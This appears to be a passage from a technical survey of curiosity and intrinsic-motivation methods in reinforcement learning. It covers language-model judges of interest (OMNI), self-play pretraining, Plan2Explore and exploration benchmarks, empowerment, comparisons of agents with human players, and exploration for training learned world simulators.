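A problem can be difficult without being worth solving. An agent in a kitchen could keep getting better at laying out cutlery in slightly new patterns, and it would earn a learning-progress reward for each one. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that an optimiser will find a trivial way to satisfy any formula for interest. They propose asking a language model what is interesting instead, since people have written so much about what they find interesting or boring.

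OMNI weights each task by the agent's learning progress, measured as the recent change in its success rate on that task. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent does well, and the model classifies the others as interesting or boring to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. A boring task with a weight of 0.5 drops to 0.0005, which makes an interesting task with a weight of 0.05 a hundred times as likely to be chosen as the boring one.

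The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction. The table gives the median, over ten runs, of the number of tasks that the agent learned to do at least 20 percent of the time.

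| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

Most of the 82 tasks were boring ones that the agent had seldom practised, so skill at the interesting tasks carried over to them. Replacing the language model with a judge that knew the researchers' classification made almost no difference. The result is strong but limited, because the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and those tasks were repeats, combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. GPT-3 could recognise redundancy, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar idea that will prove important.

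In a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent tasks and write code to check whether the agent had completed each one, so the language model was also writing the task rewards. Over a million steps, the agent learned more tasks than it did with randomly generated ones.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to environments, which a language model writes as code. The archive soon becomes too large for the model to process at once, so the model is given only a few related tasks when it generates a new one. The program then retrieves the archived tasks most similar to the new task, and a language model judges whether the new task is interesting by comparison, for example because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. Novelty search also compares each newcomer with its nearest neighbours, but it measures distance instead of using a model's judgement.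 Separating generation from evaluation makes sense because evaluating an idea is often easier for models than producing a good one.

A similar approach can be used with images. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) introduced ASAL, which looks for simulations with lifelike behaviour. It uses CLIP, a neural network trained on pictures and captions from the internet, to turn images and text into embeddings that the program can compare. In one version, described in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the program measures the cosine similarity between a simulation's images and a target, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the simulation's settings and increase that similarity. Another version searches for novelty by giving a simulation a high score if its later images resemble none of its earlier ones. In both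 versions, CLIP is used only to score the simulation, which runs by its own simple rules.

### Is this a human reward in another form?

A judge trained on human writing or captioned pictures has human preferences built in, so it is fair to object that it merely replaces the hand-written reward with one that people wrote unintentionally. OMNI's researchers also influenced their judge deliberately, by including worked examples of how to choose interesting tasks in their instructions for Crafter and BabyAI.

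The advocates largely accept the description but deny that it is a fault. Zhang and colleagues set out to imitate human judgement because formulas had failed to capture it. Hughes and colleagues add that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics, a system without direction may end up pursuing obscure theorems. They treat humans as the most important observers, partly for safety, because people cannot oversee discoveries they no longer understand. Picbreeder somewhat supports this reply, since its visitors' taste led to images that a targeted search could not re-create. A language model could supply something like that taste without needing human visitors.

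Unlike a task reward, a judgement of interest can also apply to many tasks. A request to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible" names no particular skill, and the same kind of request worked in a crafting game, a grid world and a kitchen, where a task reward such as distance walked would be of no use. A general judge therefore saves its users from specifying each task, though the system still depends on human preferences.

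A more serious worry is that such a judge would miss valuable discoveries. AlphaGo was scored by the rules of Go, and it won with moves that human professionals would have thought improbable. A judge of human taste might have dismissed them. Parikh found that language models also tend to agree on a few answers even when asked for something unusual. If a judge's idea of the unusual is equally conventional, a search that relies on it may keep returning to the same few surprises. OMNI's experiments could not detect this problem, because the researchers had supplied or could easily recognise everything worth finding.

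### Setting goals in an artificial world

Some recent systems do without a judge of interest. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, trained an agent called CARL to experiment in Lenia, a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. Each cell computes a weighted sum u of the values around it and changes its own value by 0.1 × φ(u), where

φ(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

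The cell therefore gains 0.1 when u equals μ, and loses almost 0.1 when u is far from it. The number σ sets how close u must be to μ for the cell to grow. Some settings support solitons, compact patterns that persist and often glide across the grid. Cvjetko and colleagues show that a small patch of random changes can make a soliton turn, dissolve, spread over the whole grid or become a new soliton.

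At the start of each episode, CARL draws a goal at random. The goal consists of a target τ for the total value of all cells (the "mass"), a price c for each intervention, and one of 85 versions of Lenia's rules. At every step the agent may add or remove a little mass at one spot, and it receives

r = −√(|M − τ| / N) − c (if it intervened)

where M is the current mass and N = 4,096 is the number of cells. Being 41 units away from the target costs 0.1 per step, as much as an intervention at a price of 0.1. Nothing in the formula mentions solitons, but a pattern that maintains itself is the cheapest way to hold the mass steady.

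After each 150-step episode, the researchers ran Lenia for 5,000 more steps without interference and checked whether a compact pattern survived. CARL produced solitons more often than agents that did nothing, acted at random or followed simple rules for adding and removing mass. It also produced them under Lenia rules it had not encountered before. A second agent learned to steer solitons in a given direction. Average alignment with the target direction was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and 0.76 when both the soliton and the direction were new. People could guide a soliton through a maze by changing the target direction as it moved.

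CARL shows that a general goal can lead to discoveries that the goal's formula does not describe. But people wrote CARL's reward and defined the range from which it draws its goals. Cvjetko and colleagues acknowledge that the mass target reflects a designer's intuition about Lenia, and they suggest intrinsic rewards as one way to search for phenomena that nobody can yet describe.

### Learning from programs that nobody wrote

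A second case from 2026 comes closer to removing people from the choice of problems. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models from random starting weights with no human data. One model, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language in which every string of symbols is a runnable program. The other, the learner, learns to predict the bytes the programs print.

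The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes. They instead reward output that continues what the learner has recently been able to learn. Training on a sequence would push the learner's weights in some direction. The reward is, in essence, the size of the overlap between that direction and the one in which the weights have moved over the latter half of training so far:

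r = |⟨g, P ⊙ Δθ⟩|

where g is the gradient of the learner's error on the sequence, Δθ is the difference between the learner's weights halfway through training so far and its weights now, and P rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. In a toy learner with two weights that have recently moved by (2, 1), a sequence that would push them by (1, 1) earns 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, ignoring P. Random bytes might push them by (1, −2), which earns 0, and so does a sequence that the learner has already mastered, because it barely pushes them at all.

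After self-play, the researchers tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code, none of which it had trained on. Its error fell predictably as the computation C increased, following

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more computation can't lower. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor. Published values for models trained on real text run from about 0.05 to 0.10. The similar exponents concern the rate of improvement only. Self-play cannot supply facts about the world, so its floor should be higher.

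By round 512, after about half a million new programs, the generator had also written programs that print the Fibonacci numbers, powers of 3, and quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million random programs.

They then changed the reward in models with a million parameters. The table gives the learner's error in bits per byte. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values would give an error of 8.

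| What steered the generator | Web text | Images | 8-bit audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with recent learning | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.27 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.91 |
| Immediate fall in the learner's error | 7.40 | 7.59 | 3.67 |
| Nothing (random programs) | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.93 |

Rewarding the immediate fall in error, the most direct measure of learning progress, did little better than random programs, partly because some of those runs went badly wrong. Shuffled rewards no longer identify the right programs, so they help show how much the rest of the system contributes. For text, they still gave about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs, which suggests that other parts of the system, such as replaying and altering old programs, produced much of the gain. For images, they gave little more than a third, so the reward itself mattered more.

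People still shaped the result. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several, and tuned the training settings by the learner's error on real text and DNA, though it never trained on either. New programs were built from old ones in a MAP-Elites-style archive, sorted by two features that people picked, length and loop depth. Data from hand-designed grammars did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. Every model had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Self-play can also prepare a learner for ordinary training. A learner that started from it needed 320 million tokens of audio data to converge instead of 496 million, not counting the computation spent on self-play, but its lead had narrowed considerably by the end.

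### How long has the novelty lasted?

The 2024 definition requires that something harder always comes later, so no finite experiment can show that a system meets it. Hughes and colleagues therefore also call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. Their clearest example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion variants. Its training gave priority to the tasks it could learn most from, but new abilities began to level off after about a month. A larger network and a larger set of tasks each helped the agent handle more situations, so both the agent and its world had limited its progress.

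POET trained for billions of steps, but its courses have only five kinds of feature, each with a maximum size. Hughes and colleagues expect it to level off once its networks can cross every possible terrain. OMNI's agent had only 105 learnable tasks in Crafter. AlphaGo has kept surprising experts, but only at Go. Even in Go, lasting novelty did not mean a thorough search, because researchers later beat reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

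Adding more intrinsic objectives does not necessarily help. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) evolved Lenia patterns in 100 runs of 2,500 generations each. Half the runs rewarded only stability, and the other half also rewarded patterns for being distinctive and for filling sparse regions. The added rewards made the final patterns only 0.91 percent more varied and reduced their complexity, measured by compressed file size, by 1.06 percent. Both versions already used an algorithm that preserves variety, which may explain the small difference.

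Cowsik and colleagues tested more directly whether their generator kept producing new structure. They collected programs from successive stages of its training and trained a new learner on each collection. Collections that extended to later stages contained more learnable structure, and learners trained on them predicted real text, audio and images better. The generator was therefore still adding something new and learnable at the last stage they tested. The longest runs covered about 34 billion tokens.

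## Does curiosity build useful world models in games and simulated robots?

A curious agent can learn to predict its surroundings well without learning anything that helps with a task. But in many simulated control tasks, the best agents that explored without a task reward now match agents that trained on the task from the start. In a game that requires long chains of steps, they do much worse, although exploring first makes later learning much faster.

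### What makes a world model useful

Suppose the maze robot has explored for a day, and its owner then writes a reward for driving to a particular window. The robot practises inside its world model, predicting where each series of commands would lead and what reward it would bring. If it then performs well without having practised the task in the real maze, researchers call this zero-shot control. In few-shot adaptation, the robot also gets a little real practice, and researchers compare it with a robot that starts the same practice from scratch. Tests of transfer use several tasks, and someone still has to write a reward for each, but the robot has to explore only once.

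An agent's coverage, the number of states it has visited, is easy to measure but is weak evidence that the agent has learned a useful world model. A robot that has crossed every square of a maze in one direction may still be unable to predict what happens when it reverses. Coverage also counts a useless corner as much as a corridor that every route passes through. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) calls coverage a useful proxy that does not specify what an agent should learn about its world.

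Average prediction error can also mislead, because it depends on the examples in the test. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) built a simulated room, 10 metres square, where an agent could move around and push objects within 2 metres. The agent's world model inferred from a series of images which action the agent had taken. A second network, the self-model, predicted the world model's error over the next few steps after each possible action, and the agent favoured actions with high predicted error.

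At first the agent mostly moved around, and the world model's error fell as it learned how the agent's own motion changes the view. The error then rose because the agent had begun to seek out objects, which are harder to predict. It eventually interacted with them in about 60 percent of frames, far more often than agents that acted at random. When the room held two objects, the agent gathered them and played with both at once if its self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but never if it predicted only 5.

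Haber and colleagues tested the world models on easy examples, in which only the agent moved, and on hard ones, in which an object was within reach. A world model trained on random actions also learned the easy examples well, so testing on those alone would have missed the benefit of curiosity. The curious agents' models were better at predicting objects, and what they had learned about images helped with detecting and recognising objects.

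The same experiment had a version of the noisy-TV problem without randomness. When the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses, so the agent can't work out the force from the images. Haber and colleagues note that an agent seeking prediction errors has a reason to keep pressing.

### Planning to explore

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced Plan2Explore, which uses the world model to decide where to explore as well as to learn tasks afterwards. It builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from images and trains its policy on sequences that the model imagines. Plan2Explore starts with a few random episodes and then repeats these steps:

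1. Train the world model on everything recorded so far. The model summarises past images and actions in a list of numbers, the latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. Train an ensemble of five small networks to predict features of the next image from the latent state and the action. The variance of their predictions is the intrinsic reward.
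3. Train an exploration policy inside the world model to raise the total of this reward over the imagined future.
4. Run the policy in the real environment and add the results to the recordings.

When a task arrives, the program labels the old recordings using the task's reward function and trains a network to predict the reward from the latent state. It then trains a new policy in imagination on the predicted reward.

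Planning matters because most curious agents calculate their reward only after reaching a state. They learn to return to states that used to be surprising, whereas Plan2Explore can aim for states it has never seen but predicts will be informative. To check this, the researchers tried a version that could plan only one step beyond its recordings. In the few-shot test below, that version averaged 259, compared with 644 for the full method.

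The table shows average scores, out of 1,000, on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged body walk. In the zero-shot test, agents had 3.5 million steps of experience. In the few-shot test, they had a million steps without a task reward and 150,000 with one. The task-trained Dreamer had the task reward for the same total number of steps.

| How the agent explored | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
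|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, trained on the task throughout | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore reached 81 percent of the task-trained agent's average score without any practice on the tasks, and 92 percent with a little. Random exploration reached 49 percent without practice and 22 percent with a little, so much of Plan2Explore's result without practice did not require curiosity. Random exploration beat Plan2Explore on all three tasks with a robotic finger. Plan2Explore also failed at some tasks despite its high average. For example, it scored 183 at walking on four legs, while the task-trained agent scored 921.

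The strongest evidence that Plan2Explore's world model was general comes from a simulated cheetah. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to run forwards, then used its world model to learn running backwards and flipping in either direction. Dreamer's model did about as badly as one built from random actions, even at running backwards. Plan2Explore's model did better on all three tasks. A task reward can produce a model that is good only for that task, because the agent never collects data about anything else.

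### Keeping the policy, the data or the model

An agent that has finished exploring has a policy, a set of recordings and perhaps a world model. Three benchmark studies differ mainly in which of these the agent reuses in the next task, and this matters at least as much as the choice of intrinsic reward.

In URLB, Laskin and colleagues trained agents for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then gave them 100,000 steps to learn each task, starting from the networks they had already trained. The tasks used a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and the Jaco robot arm. The best methods reached 40 to 70 percent of the score of an agent trained for 2 million steps on the task itself. When agents received exact joint positions instead of images, starting from random networks was competitive with most of the methods. In 9 of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer failed to improve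 later performance or made it worse.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* ran the image version of the benchmark with a Dreamer agent and suggests why a world model helps when the agent moves to a new task. Without one, everything the agent carries over was trained on the intrinsic reward. For example, a network that estimates how much novelty lies ahead is little help in estimating how fast the robot will run. A world model stays valid when the reward changes because the environment still works the same way.

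| Agent | Explored first? | World model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 18% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes | No | 39% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 77% |
| The study's full method | Yes | Yes | 94% |

Exploration added about 21 percentage points without a world model and 48 with one. The full method keeps the world model and always discards the old value estimates. It keeps the exploration policy for the walking robots but not for the arm, because a policy that moves the arm far from its starting position can miss the target. With a world model, longer exploration generally improved results for every family of intrinsic rewards.

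Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, kept only the recordings from exploration. In their benchmark, ExORL, an agent explores for a million steps, a program labels each recorded step with the reward for a new task, and a second agent learns from the labelled recordings without acting. A single set of recordings from the walker was enough to nearly solve standing and walking and to make good progress on running. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, average scores were 106 percent higher with the exploratory recordings than with those of an agent that had practised only standing. This comparison favours exploration, because standing still produces little information about running, but anyone who reuses old task data for a new purpose is in the same situation.

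Their tests with the Jaco arm show why greater coverage can be worse. Random actions produced better data for a reaching task than any of the eight exploration methods. The exploring agents moved the arm into positions outside its workspace, where it could earn no reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. Results for the same arm were similar on the pixel benchmark, where random actions and rewards for competence worked better than rewards for surprise or coverage.

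### Rewards for being in control

Competence rewards, the third family in these comparisons, value what an agent can reliably bring about. Empowerment measures this for a state s as

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

where A is the next action, S′ is the state that follows, I is the information that the action gives about that state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If a robot can move to four different squares, and each command always works, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end where three of the four commands run into a wall, only two outcomes are possible and empowerment is 1 bit. On ice that carries the robot to a random square whatever it does, empowerment is 0.

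Skill discovery applies a similar idea to longer behaviour. In DIAYN, a well-known version, the program draws a random skill number z at the start of an episode and gives it to the policy. A second network tries to guess the number from the states the agent reaches. The reward is

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

where q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct number and p is the chance of drawing it. With 50 equally likely skills, an agent earns nothing if the network can only guess blindly, and log₂ (0.5 / 0.02) ≈ 4.6 bits if it gives the correct number a probability of 0.5. The agent therefore learns 50 ways of behaving that are easy to tell apart, which need not be useful ones.

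*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared empowerment with novelty and information gain in a grid world with walls, ice and lava. One type of agent knew its exact position and kept a table of what each action had done. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it often died when it slipped from the ice into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. An agent that sought the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death than the agents that sought only one of them.

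A second type of agent, based on Dreamer, had to learn a representation of the grid from images. The researchers let it explore four kinds of grid, which were either safe or harmful and either predictable or random, then gave it a task reward in new grids of the same kind. Rewards for novelty and information gain prepared the agent better for predictable grids, while a reward for empowerment prepared it better for random ones. The combined rewards generally matched or beat each single reward, though their advantage was smaller than with the table-based agent.

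Learned representations also caused two failures. The agent's internal codes for familiar places kept changing as its world model trained, so a count of those codes made old places look new. The novelty-seeking agent earned reward this way and explored less than the others. The agent that sought information gain fixated on randomly moving walls. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often fails to distinguish randomness from ignorance in practice, but this result depends on their formula, which compares the world model's prediction of the current state with its estimate after seeing the image. A random event always changes that estimate, even when the agent has nothing left to learn about the rules. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust this common shortcut, but weaker evidence against information gain itself.

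### Twenty-four rewards in one framework

Earlier studies compared only a few intrinsic rewards at a time, often with different learning algorithms. In November 2026, Keller and colleagues tested 24 of them with the same Dreamer agent. Nine were curiosity rewards, four rewarded the entropy of visited states and eleven rewarded competence. The researchers classed random network distillation and Never Give Up as curiosity because both use prediction errors, although both measure how new a state is. Each reward could influence the world model only through the experience the agent collected.

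The researchers also varied how the world model learned to represent its observations:

- DreamerV3 reconstructs the current image or sensor readings from the latent state.
- NE-Dreamer predicts an encoded version of the next observation.
- R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to an encoded version of the current observation.

The last two never reconstruct an image, so they have less need to store irrelevant details. But they may also drop details that matter for a later task.

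The zero-shot tests included 25 control tasks. In these, the agent received readings from its body instead of images and explored for a million steps. With many of the rewards, it scored as high as an agent trained on the task. The researchers also used Craftax Classic, a fast version of the game Crafter, where the agent sees images and must gather materials, make tools and use them to reach further materials. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best agent reached 51 percent of the task-trained agent's score.

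On the control tasks, many of the entropy and competence rewards beat a baseline agent that explored with random actions, but they gave no benefit over it in Craftax, where simple prediction error was among the best rewards. Keller and colleagues attribute the difference to the game's structure, in which each achievement may depend on several earlier ones and the physics is little help. Images alone don't explain the difference, because agents that learned a simulated walker from images still did about as well as task-trained agents.

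#### Learning a task after exploring

For the few-shot tests, the researchers kept the world model and the recordings but replaced the networks that choose actions and predict rewards. Any advantage therefore came from the model and the recordings. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as many.

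That ratio leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, a single task took 5.5 million steps, more than the 3.11 million it replaced. If every later task also saved about 2.6 million steps, the total savings would exceed the exploration steps by the second task. The exact ratio is uncertain because the researchers measured the two learning curves in slightly different ways.

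Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up's mix of episodic and lifetime novelty supplies a kind of memory that Dreamer lacks. In their version, however, when the agent trains its policy, the short-term memory covers only the 15 steps of an imagined sequence, so it can't record a whole game.

More elaborate rewards were not reliably better. The table gives average gains over learning from scratch, as percentages of a task-trained agent's score. The averages cover nine few-shot settings, with three tests for each of the three kinds of world model.

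| Simple reward | Gain | More elaborate relatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the latent state | 17.7 | Features from an inverse model (ICM) | 12.8 |
| | | Contrastive features over time (C-TeC) | 0.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8 | MAX | 18.0 |
| | | CIG | 10.7 |
| Random network distillation | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy (a variant of APT) | −1.7 | Proto-RL | 25.8 |

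ICM, the original curiosity module, learned its own features to filter out distractions. A modern world model already seems to provide good enough features. With entropy rewards, however, Proto-RL gained a great deal from learning a better way to compare states.

#### How strong is the case for curiosity?

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity combined with reconstruction works best overall. They ranked all 24 rewards in six settings on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). With the most suitable kind of world model, the four best rewards in each family averaged 83 for curiosity, 65 for entropy and 53 for competence.

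Comparing the best four rewards of each type favours curiosity over entropy, because curiosity's four were chosen from nine candidates, while entropy had only four. Proto-RL, an entropy reward, also had the highest gain in the table above. Competence came last even though its best four were chosen from eleven candidates, so selection cannot explain its result. But the final tests put competence rewards at a disadvantage by measuring only the world model and ignoring the skills the agents had learned, and several of the empowerment rewards were rough approximations of the original methods. There is good evidence that curiosity gathers useful data in these environments, but weaker evidence that it is better than a well-designed entropy reward.

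The best combination of world model and reward also changed with the test. In one transfer experiment, agents explored an environment meant for teaching a two-legged walker to stand, then learned to walk and run using their world models' predictions. R2-Dreamer could transfer very well when agents received readings from the walker's body. When agents received images instead, DreamerV3 worked particularly well with curiosity and entropy rewards, while competence rewards did much worse than both. In Craftax, competence rewards worked better with the two models that don't reconstruct images.

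In RoboKitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, the results were less consistent. An agent that explored with random network distillation opened the microwave in every test. None of the 24 rewards led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20 percent of attempts. The researchers ran the methods with different versions of the code, so they warn against ranking them by these results.

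#### Too much practice in imagination

Training a policy inside a world model takes no real experience. To test whether more of this training does harm, Keller and colleagues gave the new policy 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 rounds of imagined training before any real practice. For the walker, more imagined training improved both the policy's first attempts and its later learning.

In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 rounds improved the first attempts but made later learning worse. Going to 500,000 rounds didn't improve the first attempts any further and made later learning significantly worse still. This is probably because the world model predicts well only in familiar situations, so a policy that practises in it for too long settles on what works in the familiar part of the game and then struggles to learn the steps that lead further. A high zero-shot score can therefore be a poor guide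 to how quickly an agent will learn from real practice.

### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Exploration can be judged against people as well as against task-trained agents. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Lidayan, Du and colleagues studied 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 who played a slightly simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes. Participants saw no score and received no goal. The researchers recorded how much of the map the players explored and which achievements they reached, such as making a pickaxe.

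The study compared the players with four kinds of agent. Three were trained for a million steps each, one with an entropy reward (APT), one with a novelty reward (NovelD), and one with a task reward for achievements. The fourth acted at random. None of the agents had a world model, so the study tested exploration rather than whether a world model is useful.

Adults did better than both intrinsically rewarded agents, NovelD and APT, on all five measures of exploration, although they took only about 2,700 actions on average. NovelD did about as well as the children, except that it explored less of the map. APT did worse than the children on every measure except breadth of achievements. The agents with a task reward matched the adults on average achievements per game, so the learning algorithm could reach that level with a suitable reward.

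People could use a lifetime's experience to guess that a tree gives wood, and more than half of the adults and three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft. The researchers found that Minecraft experience had little effect on the results, and they gave the agents labels for objects instead of raw images to make the comparison fairer. But an agent that starts from nothing still has to discover what an adult assumes, so better curiosity cannot explain the whole gap between people and agents.

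APT also shows how an agent can pursue the wrong version of its goal. Its reward was for entropy, yet the researchers measured lower entropy in APT than in the other trained agents. Their measure included only what the player faced, what it carried and whether its condition had improved, while APT's reward was based on everything in view. APT could therefore earn reward from new arrangements of trees and grass that made no difference to what it could do.

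#### What do people seek?

Lidayan and colleagues also calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment for each player. Adults who scored higher on all three tended to reach more achievements. Among children, this was true of entropy and empowerment but not of information gain, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect. The information gain result for adults is not very secure, since the study's 2025 preprint reported no significant link.

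The researchers suggest that empowerment helps drive human exploration. Their correlations don't establish this, because progress in the game can raise both entropy and empowerment. A player who makes a pickaxe can reach new kinds of state, which increases entropy. The researchers totalled empowerment over all the states a player had experienced, so it also tends to grow with progress, whatever the player was trying to do.

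Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. The researchers therefore propose rewarding variety early and control later. Mantiuk and colleagues' work with combined rewards offers some support for mixing the two kinds of motive, though they did not change the mixture over time.

Training an agent on empowerment would have taken too much computation, so Lidayan and colleagues did not do it. Keller and colleagues tried approximations of empowerment in nearly the same game, and competence rewards were the weakest family of rewards in that study. Empowerment can only reward control over things the agent has learned to recognise, whereas people begin the game already knowing what a tree and an axe are for. No one has tested whether empowerment would work better for an agent that started with similar knowledge.

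## Does curiosity improve large learned simulators?

Plan2Explore and the agents in Keller and colleagues' study used compact world models to plan and practise. A large learned simulator is a world model that generates what a person would see after each action, such as the next frame of a game or the next lines on a computer screen. Developers usually train these models on recordings. A few projects have added agents that choose what to explore, and these projects report better predictions. In most of them, though, exploration improved a model that had already learned from other data, and the baseline was usually an agent that acted at random.

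### Where the training data come from

A simulator has to learn what follows a particular action, so ordinary video isn't quite enough. Developers can record people's button presses along with the screen, but this is expensive. They can also train a second model to work out the actions from the video. The developer si.inc, which builds models that operate computers, explains that this works for screen recordings because if a "K" appears, the user almost certainly pressed the K key. Genie, a model from Google DeepMind that generates playable two-dimensional games, learns its own codes for actions from the changes between frames. Savov, Kazemi and colleagues note in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* that a simulator of the game Doom instead learned from an agent built to play that game.

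Several models from 2026 also start from recordings. World Labs trained its model Atlas on text, images, video, camera geometry and depth, among other data, according to Turing Post's *What comes next for AI our bet is world models*. Induction Labs trained Photon-1, which predicts what will happen on a computer screen, on 18 years of video of people demonstrating computer tasks, gmagazine reports. World models for robots often combine internet video, which has no action labels, with a smaller set of action-labeled robot recordings.

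Recordings mostly show what people or trained agents normally do. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Action Verifier* that this suits a policy better than a world model. A policy mainly has to pick the best actions, but a world model must also predict the results of clumsy, exploratory and random ones. If every recording shows a robot lifting a cup correctly, the model has little evidence about what happens when the gripper closes too early.

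Collecting every missing case is rarely practical. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) explains that a robot can only act in real time, a single action in machine learning research may mean training a model for days, and checking a scientific result can take months. An agent that picks the most informative actions could therefore save a lot of time and money.

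### An explorer in place of random play

Savov and colleagues (CVPR 2025) wanted to train a simulator without recordings of human play. They built an open version of Genie and trained it on random play in 200 platform games, then in 50 games whose controls they had matched by hand. From this, the model learned roughly what five actions do (left, right, up, down and jump), but the random play explored little of each game.

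They then trained an agent to go where the simulator was unsure. The simulator divides a frame into patches and gives each patch a probability for each of 1,024 visual codes. To calculate the agent's reward, the program:

1. Gives the simulator two earlier frames and the agent's actions, and has it predict the next three frames, the last of which is the current one.
2. Calculates the entropy of the probabilities for each patch of that frame, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.
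3. Averages the most uncertain quarter of the patches and rescales the result.

A patch has an entropy of 10 bits if the simulator gives all 1,024 codes equal probability, and 0 bits if it gives one code a probability of 1. Suppose six of eight patches show a still background and have 0 bits, and the other two have 3 and 5 bits. Averaging the top quarter of patches gives the agent a reward of 4 before rescaling, whereas averaging all eight would give only 1. Using the top quarter keeps the still background from diluting the reward for the parts that move.

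This reward measures the entropy of the simulator's predictions, not how much the simulator would learn. Its predictions for a patch of random static would stay high in entropy however long it trained, so the method could suffer from the noisy-TV problem in a more random environment. In the three games the researchers chose for the main test, the agents learned to move forward and get past obstacles.

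For each of these games, the researchers collected 10,000 sessions from the explorer and 10,000 from a random agent, and trained copies of the same simulator further on each set. The table shows the results when the simulators generated one frame at a time.

| Game | Image accuracy, random play | Image accuracy, explorer | Response to actions, random play | Response to actions, explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
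| Adventure Island II | 27.82 | 33.61 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 34.85 | 37.77 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Smurfs | 22.16 | 29.53 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

Image accuracy is measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a gain of 10 cuts the squared error to a tenth. The gain of 7.4 in Smurfs therefore removes roughly four-fifths of the squared error. Response to actions is how many decibels of accuracy a simulator loses when it is given a random action instead of the true one, so a simulator whose output didn't depend on the action would score 0.

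The explorer's data helped in all three games, and 19 people who rated clips from two of the games also found the simulator trained on that data closer to the real game. But the gain in image accuracy may overstate how much the simulator learned about the games' rules. Before the further training, the researchers used scenes from the explorer's sessions to retune the part of the simulator that turns codes back into pictures, so some of the gain could come from tuning on images of later scenes. The simulator's response to actions is a better measure of whether it learned what the buttons do, and that response improved only slightly in Super Mario Bros.

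Savov and colleagues also compared their explorer with agents that used two earlier curiosity rewards, based on errors in predicting random or learned features. Their explorer found situations in which the simulator made larger errors, but the researchers did not report whether training the simulator on the other agents' data would have improved it less.

### Looking for failures in Minecraft

Odyssey, a world-model company, applied a similar idea to a simulator that had already learned from human play in Minecraft. *Introducing PROWL-1* (Hawke, 2026) describes an agent that plays the game and earns a reward for finding situations where the simulator goes wrong. The errors may be in shapes, movement, visual consistency or the response to actions. The simulator then trains on the sessions that expose these failures, and as it improves, the agent has to find harder cases.

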